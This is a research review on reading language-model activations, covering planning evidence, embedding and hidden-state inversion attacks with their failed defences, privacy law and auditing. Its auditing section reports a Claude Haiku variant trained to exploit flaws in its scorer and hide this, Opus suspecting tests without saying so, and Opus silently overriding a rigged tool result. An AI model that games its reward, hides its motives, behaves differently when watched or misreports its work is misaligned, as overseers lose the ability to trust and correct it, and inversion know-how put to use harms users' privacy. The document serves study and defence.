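*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, that moves through a grid of walls and open squares towards a goal. A decoder reads the activations of three tokens and predicts the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it can't, for example, base the fifth move on its own guess at the fourth. A prediction counts as correct at length *N* only if all of the first *N* moves are right.

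The best decoder got the first move right 66% of the time from activations saved after the agent had reasoned about the grid, compared with 42% from activations saved before. For longer sequences, it did better with the activations saved before the reasoning, getting the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode and the rest of the route harder.

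Random guessing among four directions would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because a decoder could do better from the goal's location alone. If the goal lies up and to the right in an open grid, and the agent picks either direction with equal probability at each step, such a decoder would get five moves right 3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues also found that the activations contain a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions, so their decoder could be computing part of the route from that map.

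One way to test whether the decoder is working out the route itself is to vary its size. If it were, larger decoders should consistently do better, but a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one. This is reasonable evidence that the decoder isn't working out the route, although a larger decoder can also do worse because 3,000 training routes are too few for it.

To test whether the agent uses these activations, the team also replaced them with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. Replacing a single layer at the kind of tokens the decoder reads had no effect on the agent's moves. Replacing every layer did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the move. The decoder can therefore partly read the route from tokens where the researchers couldn't show that it affects the agent's moves.

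### Removing the representation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, made such a causal test part of their definition of planning. They use sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a few active features out of thousands. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later word if it meets two conditions:

1. The feature's direction promotes that word, according to the model's own output matrix.
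2. Subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

If the feature affects the word only immediately before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

The definition builds on earlier work with the rabbit couplet. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the second line with "a powerful habit" instead. This experiment is more direct than the mouse one because it removes something the model had computed itself.

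Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last moment, where they combined clues about sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". A decent rhyme therefore doesn't show that the model planned it. A decoder could also correctly predict "habit" from the first line even if the model hadn't planned the word.

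The same model sometimes plans when it writes code. Of 60 short programming tasks that the model solved, the method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1. A feature was already promoting "1" eight tokens before the model wrote it. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

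Some cases are unclear because the model may be rereading the prompt. In one, a feature promoted the word "for", and suppressing the feature removed "for" from the output. But "for" was also in the prompt, so the feature might have represented a word the model had already read. The team excludes all such cases from its counts, along with cases where changing the feature turned the output into gibberish, since damage to the model can remove a word without affecting any plan.

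A feature could meet the second condition without directly influencing the later word. Subtracting it may change the next token, and the later word could then disappear because the model is continuing different text. A stricter test would force the model to write its original next token and then check whether the later word still changes.

### Computing ahead or leaving useful traces

Even if a feature passes this stricter test, the model may not have computed it to help with later text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons an activation can help with tokens further ahead. In pre-caching, the model computes something for later tokens that doesn't help it predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help later too. For example, a model that has just read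 about lava may represent "volcano" to choose its next word, and the same feature will help it, or a decoder, predict text three sentences ahead.

The difference can be traced to training. Attention lets later positions use earlier activations, so training on the error at position *j* also adjusts the computation at every earlier position *i*. Wu and colleagues removed these adjustments and kept only those where *i* = *j*. A model trained in this "myopic" way is never rewarded for preparing information for later positions, although it can still use whatever earlier positions computed. The performance gap between it and a normal model indicates the value of pre-caching.

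The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. A small transformer can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each one when the number arrives. Normally trained models learned to do this even when only 1% of positions required the sum, which meant about 90% of the sines were never used. The myopic models did little better than a model that always answered zero.

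This experiment also avoids the problem of a decoder that computes the answer itself. The probe that found the sines was linear, and over this range a number has almost no linear relationship with the sine of ten times that number, so the probe couldn't have computed the sines from the input. The model must have computed them.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens. The normal model had an average error (cross-entropy) of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a version that could see only the current token 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of earlier text without preparing anything for later. In the Pythia family, the gap between normal and myopic models grew with size, up to the largest model tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, and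 passages of 64 tokens are too short to show preparation that helps only several paragraphs later.

Decoders and removal experiments can't tell pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because either can predict and influence later text. Nainani and colleagues' definition requires a feature to affect the next token, so it excludes the clearest kind of pre-caching, such as the sines in Wu and colleagues' task, which were useful only later. The distinction matters more for learning whether a model works towards a goal than for learning what it will write.

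### Echo and evidence

The evidence that verbalizers mostly echo their input is strong for the tests researchers have used most. Llama answered the standard questions equally well from the text, and verbalizers tended to fill gaps with their own knowledge. The evidence is weaker for verbalizers in general, because newer ones recover secret words that no prompt contains. A verbalizer's forecast is best treated as a hypothesis. Long, detailed forecasts deserve more suspicion than short ones because verbalizers are least reliable on details.

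The evidence that some plans are real doesn't depend on verbalizers. Suppressing "rabbit" changed how Haiku's line ended, and suppressing "1" broke Gemma's program. But each of these plans concerns a single word, at most about a line ahead, and not every model makes them. Jung and colleagues' experiment affected longer stretches of text, changing the share of social events in whole stories, but it worked in only one of two models.

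The causal evidence for planning whole paragraphs is incomplete. When Pochinkov and colleagues moved activations from a paragraph break into a blank context, Llama often wrote about the right subject, so those activations are enough to steer a paragraph when the model has no other context. In the original context, the model can also attend to the prompt, so it might write the same paragraph even if someone erased the topic from the activations at the break.

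A convincing experiment would erase the decoded topic at the paragraph break, leave the prompt in place, force the paragraph's original first token, and check whether the paragraph's topic still changed. A change would show that the model was using the information the decoder extracted. If the topic stayed the same, the model might have kept a copy at another position or worked out the topic again from the prompt. None of these studies combined such a test with a predictor given only the recovered prompt.

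## Privacy and dual-use risks of activation decoders

Researchers care a great deal whether a decoder has found a model's plan or only recovered the prompt, but the distinction hardly matters for the privacy of the person who wrote the prompt. If a patient asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, anyone who recovers the question from the model's activations has learned something private, whatever the model was going to answer. How easily they can do this depends on which vectors and what access to the model they have.

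### Where vectors leave their owner's control

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to let a chatbot search their documents. They split the documents into passages, embed each passage and store the vectors in a database. An intruder who copies the database gets one sentence embedding per passage and can usually query the encoder that produced it. This access is enough to run vec2text, which recovered patients' names from embeddings of clinical notes, and later zero-shot attacks.

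Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, designed their attack, ZSinvert, with such a breach in mind. Like other zero-shot attacks, it steers a language model towards text whose embedding is close to the stolen vector. It then asks the model for sentences similar to the best result and repeats the search. The attack took about 30 seconds per text on a single graphics card when tested on the openings of emails from the energy company Enron.

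GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructed emails leaked information about the original, depending on the encoder. The test was lenient, because GPT-4 had to answer yes if a reconstruction leaked any information at all. Token F1 was only 22 with the encoder that scored 92%, but even a poor reconstruction can reveal a lot. The attack turned the vector of an email congratulating someone on becoming an MD into garbled text that still mentioned the congratulations, the promotion and "MD".

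Some intruders can read the stored text without inverting any vectors. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, describes a typical setup in which the database stores each passage next to its vector. Inversion matters when a company keeps the text elsewhere or sends only the vectors to an outside service.

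People who hold hidden states are usually in a stronger position. In split inference, a user's device runs the first layers of a model that is too large for it and sends the states to a server, which runs the rest. The server receives a state for every token of the prompt, and for the answer too, since the model processes its own output as it writes. Dong and colleagues point out that in Petals, a system that spreads one model over several computers, each server needs all the weights to choose which layers to run. Its operator therefore has white-box access and the states at every position, which is all that SIPIT and Token Basis Selection require. Dong and colleagues didn't attack a real service, but a dishonest operator would have the same inputs they used in their experiments.

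To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, a model also saves two vectors per token at each layer, called a key and a value, in its attention cache. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as a natural setting for SIPIT, and Dong and colleagues expect their attacks to work there too, though both teams experimented on hidden states. A full cache may be the easiest target for an attacker who has the model's weights. In models such as Llama, a token's value at the first layer depends only on the token itself, so the attacker could look up each first-layer value in a table covering the whole vocabulary.

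Outside auditors may receive hidden states so that they can check a model for factual errors, jailbreaks or backdoors. Auditors without the model's weights need a trained inverter to recover text from the states. Concealing which model produced the states offers little protection. Dong and colleagues trained small autoencoders on the states of three well-known models. Each autoencoder reconstructed states from variants of its own model with much less error than states from unrelated models, and this difference identified the model family almost perfectly.

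An inverter trained on Llama 3.1 also worked on Llama 3, with a token F1 of 79 on counselling prompts. White-box attacks were less successful without the exact weights. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3 to imitate a medical variant and used this copy to attack the variant, token F1 was only 43.

A service can also expose final-layer states by accident if it returns enough next-token probabilities, which is how PILS obtains them.

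### Defences and their costs

Dong and colleagues tested four defences at the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using counselling prompts and their trained inverter. They measured the attack's success by the similarity between recovered and original prompts, on a scale up to 100. They measured the defences' effect on the model's performance by its accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | How it works | Effect on the attack | Cost to the model |
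|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits | Almost none | Slight loss at 4 bits |
| Dropout | Sets random numbers in each state to zero | Similarity still above 70 with 70% zeros | Close to guessing with 70% zeros |
| Noisy inputs | Adds noise to the tokens' starting vectors | Almost none at a noise level of 0.01; effective from 0.05 | MMLU below 40% at 0.01; guessing from 0.05 |
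| Differential privacy | Limits the size of the numbers in each state and adds noise | None at settings with a mild cost | Severe before the attack fails |

The inverter tolerated more damage than the model did. Dong and colleagues think this is hard to avoid because the remaining layers need states that still carry the text's meaning, which an inverter can also use.

Differential privacy normally guarantees that replacing one input with another changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. Llama lost little accuracy at ε = 5,000, but the factor there is so large that the guarantee offers no practical protection, and the inverter worked as well as it did without noise. Another attack, Token Basis Selection, recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest noise level tested, so a defender who had tried only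 that attack would have concluded that the noise worked.

Companies can also add noise to sentence embeddings before storing them. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount greatly weakened vec2text while barely affecting search. But Zhang and colleagues report that ZSinvert still works with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each number, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and a wrong guess has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true one, like vec2text's nearly correct versions of the sentence about Nabo Gass. Without noise, the true text scores 0.01 higher than the guess. The two embeddings are √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14 apart, so the noise typically changes this lead by only

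0.01 × 0.14 = 0.0014.

Even with noise at this level, the true text is still the best match nearly every time. The noise therefore leaves most of the information in place and mainly disrupts attacks trained on clean vectors. Much stronger noise would hide the wording, but it would also make search less accurate.

A secret rotation of all the vectors in a database would preserve every cosine similarity, so it would not reduce search quality. It would stop an attacker who has only the vectors. But *ALGEN* fits a linear map from one set of vectors to another, and a rotation is linear, so an attacker with a modest number of leaked texts and their vectors could probably undo it.

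Stronger protections keep outsiders from reading the activations at all. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read, but Dong and colleagues consider the overhead of current versions unacceptable for language models. They recommend confidential computing, which shields a program's memory from whoever runs the machine. Some AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 chip already support it. Confidential computing helps against a curious cloud provider but not against an auditor who is meant to receive the activations.

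They also suspect that models with layers of different widths would be harder to invert, because a narrow layer might lose information. This is speculative, and a narrow layer may not lose enough to prevent inversion. A state needs to hold only about 17 bits about its own token, and even a few dozen numbers can hold far more than that.

### The legal status of vectors

European data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person. If a vector counts as personal data, whoever stores it needs a legal basis, and the person concerned can ask to see it or have it deleted.

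In 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data. Its paper concerned only the weights, so it doesn't settle whether the vectors a model computes from a user's prompt are personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored hidden states deserve the same protection as the prompt. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise companies to treat a leak of sentence embeddings as a leak of the original documents.

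Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD) states in *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a 2026 guide for public bodies, that embedding vectors made from personal data generally remain personal data. BayLfD bases this on similarity search rather than inversion. For example, someone could embed the sentence "Maria Huber is in debt" and check whether any stored vector lies close to it. A vector could therefore be personal data even if nobody could reconstruct its text. BayLfD separately tells public bodies to prevent attackers from reconstructing data from the database.

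The DSK guidance of October 2025 requires a legal basis for embedding personal data and storing the result, even though it describes the exact meaning of a stored embedding as impossible to trace and doesn't discuss inversion. It also applies people's rights of access, correction and deletion to the vector database. Deletion is much easier there than in a trained model, because a company can remove each entry separately.

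Neither document covers hidden states, so whether they count as personal data depends on general rules about when data is anonymous. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the people in it. According to Europrivacy, the European Data Protection Board has since adopted guidelines on anonymous data that take account of the ruling. In February 2026, France's highest administrative court held that service providers must generally treat data as personal if people can in practice be re-identified from it, even if this takes some effort, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

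These rulings weren't about vectors. If courts applied the same test to vectors, whether one counts as anonymous would depend on how good the attacks are. When anyone can query the encoder and an attack takes 30 seconds, it's hard to call the embedding of an identifiable person's email anonymous. Someone who receives hidden states from a closed model they can't query would have a better argument that the data is anonymous.

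The law may change. BayLfD notes in longer guidance from March 2026 that the European Commission proposed amendments to the data protection rules and the AI Act in November 2025. Some of the regulators' practical work still concerns trained models rather than the vectors they compute. Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the French authority CNIL was looking for organisations to try PANAME, a tool that tests whether outsiders can extract personal data that a model was trained on.

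### What unspoken content adds

An attacker who recovers a prompt can usually work out most of what a decoder of unspoken content would reveal, either by drawing conclusions about the writer or by running the same model on the prompt. Decoding unspoken content therefore adds the most risk when the attacker has too few vectors to recover the text, or wants to search thousands of conversations for one trait.

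Verbalizers can reveal traits of users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders' descriptions mention traits such as gender or occupation when the model can infer them from the conversation. They also investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer, such as Russian or Korean, well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model apparently treated the user as a native speaker of that language because of spurious cues.

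A description can therefore accurately reflect the model's inference about a person even when that inference is wrong. Anyone who read only the descriptions from the Russian conversation would have formed an unfounded belief about the user's origins. It is still conjecture that anyone could use such descriptions to sort large numbers of people by health, religion or politics.

If an app runs a model on a message while the user is still typing, the model's hidden states will contain sentences the user later deletes. Ordinary inversion should recover those sentences as easily as any other text the model has read, although these studies didn't test it on drafts.

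The other kind of draft is a paragraph that the model might have written next. *ParaScopes* suggests that an eavesdropper could often learn the paragraph's general subject but few of its details. The paragraph is only one of several possible continuations, and the user didn't write it. Exposing it could still harm the user if, for example, it contained a likely diagnosis that the model had inferred but not yet mentioned. None of the future-text experiments has recovered anything so specific about a real person.

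Confidential system prompts are at more immediate risk. The model has already read these instructions, which a company places before the user's messages, so an attacker with the states at every position can recover them like the rest of the prompt. States from later in the conversation reflect them too. According to Denamganaï, activation oracles are trained partly by answering questions about a hidden system prompt from activations. Judging by the results on ordinary prompts, recovering a long system prompt word for word from a single later state would be much harder.

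### Auditing a model with the same tools

Developers want to read activations to find faults in their own models. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes answered in the wrong language, and the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations led the team to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The team then found such examples in the training data.

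In another case, the auditors asked Opus to solve a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how the model's internal features influence its output, supported this explanation.

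The auditors also looked for signs that Opus was treating its conversations as tests, since a safety test is less informative if the model behaves differently in real use. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. In 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations met this standard. In seven of those 10, Opus's written output never indicated that it might be in a test.

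Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of the model's activations showed suspicion of being tested in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages allow comparisons between tests but don't measure how strongly the model suspected anything. In a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens examined often missed the relevant passage.

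To get the figure for real conversations, the team had to decode activations from chats that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. But the same verbalizer, run on the same activations, can also describe the users, and its descriptions sometimes quote the conversation word for word. A file of audit results can therefore contain private text even if the auditor never receives a transcript.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an autoencoder could help uncover a known hidden motive. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI auditor with an autoencoder, but without the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

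Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study from which Haiku had learned about the flaws, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. The verbalizer started as a copy of this version of Haiku, so it had already learned about the study. A decoder can thus reveal facts from a model's training data as well as from its prompt.

### Acting on a false description

An auditor who finds a surprising description can compare it with the transcript, run further tests and discard it if it's wrong. But people may never find out that a description links them to wrongdoing.

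Suppose a platform used a verbalizer to look for users who were planning violence. If one description in 1,000 raised a false alarm and the platform checked 50 activations per conversation, the share of innocent conversations with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%,

or about 49,000 in every million. This assumes independent errors. If errors cluster in the same conversations, the platform would wrongly flag fewer people but have more apparent evidence against each of them.

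The search for test awareness produced a mild version of this problem. It flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. A search for violent intent might similarly flag crime novelists.

Reading the descriptions more carefully wouldn't reliably catch the errors. In Denamganaï's experiment, a judge given the descriptions could barely tell a true account of a conversation from one with a claim or two changed. A change that small could be the difference between asking how to treat an overdose and asking how to cause one.

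Direct questions may be even riskier because they can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that an activation oracle asked whether the model represents a user as Russian could guess a plausible answer from the question. Rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about 10%, and one oracle confidently invented an irrelevant explanation for an answer about electronic locks.

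A false description of a user may also break European data protection law. DSK applies that law's accuracy principle to false statements about people in a chatbot's output, and the principle presumably covers such descriptions too.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to keep the hidden states on the developer's own machines, run the auditor's tests there, and share only the results. Auditors can also replace a verbalizer, which may write anything, with narrow classifiers that each answer one fixed question about an activation.

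The classifier results that auditors see also need limits. An auditor who ran 4,096 linear classifiers with linearly independent weights on one state of Llama 3 8B and saw the exact weighted sums could solve for all 4,096 numbers in the state and then try to recover the text from it. Seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no answers can also identify a token from a vocabulary of 128,000. Auditors and developers should therefore agree on the classifiers in advance and release totals over many conversations instead of individual scores.

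A classifier may also be more accurate for questions an auditor already has in mind. In Denamganaï's test with hints, a simple probe found information that was missing from the descriptions. But a classifier finds only what someone has thought to look for, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the language problem. A reasonable compromise would be to use free-text decoders on artificial or volunteered conversations, then build a narrow classifier for other people's conversations once the auditors know what to look for.

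Retention limits have little downside when nobody needs the vectors again. A service can discard hidden states as soon as it has used them and delete its attention cache when the conversation ends. A vector database has to last longer, but DSK notes that ordinary deletion schedules work there too. If a company deletes a document but keeps its embedding, an attacker may still be able to recover part of the document. The same schedules should cover any descriptions produced during an audit.

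For now, the amount of compute that decoding requires also helps protect users. A verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. The company is working to reduce the compute the method needs.

### Publishing decoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and the trained autoencoders for several open models. Anyone can also try the autoencoders on a public website. Dong and colleagues released the code for their attacks and informed OpenAI, Meta and the developers of Qwen. They acknowledge that attackers may use their work but argue that publicity will encourage providers to adopt protections such as confidential computing.

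Much of the case for openness comes from what outsiders have done with released tools. Denamganaï tested published autoencoders and found weaknesses that reconstruction scores can't reveal. Seputis and colleagues could rerun vec2text because the original team had released some of its models, though gaps in that release left several results unexplained. Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway, since another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a method much like Anthropic's at about the same time. Verbalizers also add little for an attacker who has an open model's weights and its hidden states at every position, because SIPIT can recover the exact text from these, while a verbalizer produces only a loose description with errors.

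The case for restricting release is that a finished decoder reduces the skill and money an attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues warn that their attack is simple enough for "primitive adversaries". Unlike SIPIT, a verbalizer works from a single activation, and its readable summaries suit someone searching for a topic or trait. Decoders may work on more models than their makers intended, as Dong and colleagues' inverter did on Llama 3. Nobody can recall a decoder after people have downloaded it, and users of services built on open models have no say in its release.

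For open models, the case for releasing decoders looks stronger, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train one, and outside checks have already exposed serious faults. A verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so publishing one for a closed model such as Claude would mean publishing a modified version of that model. Auditors with on-site access could run some of the same checks without a public release. A decoder trained on private conversations is a poor candidate for release, whether its target is open or closed, because it might reproduce parts of them.
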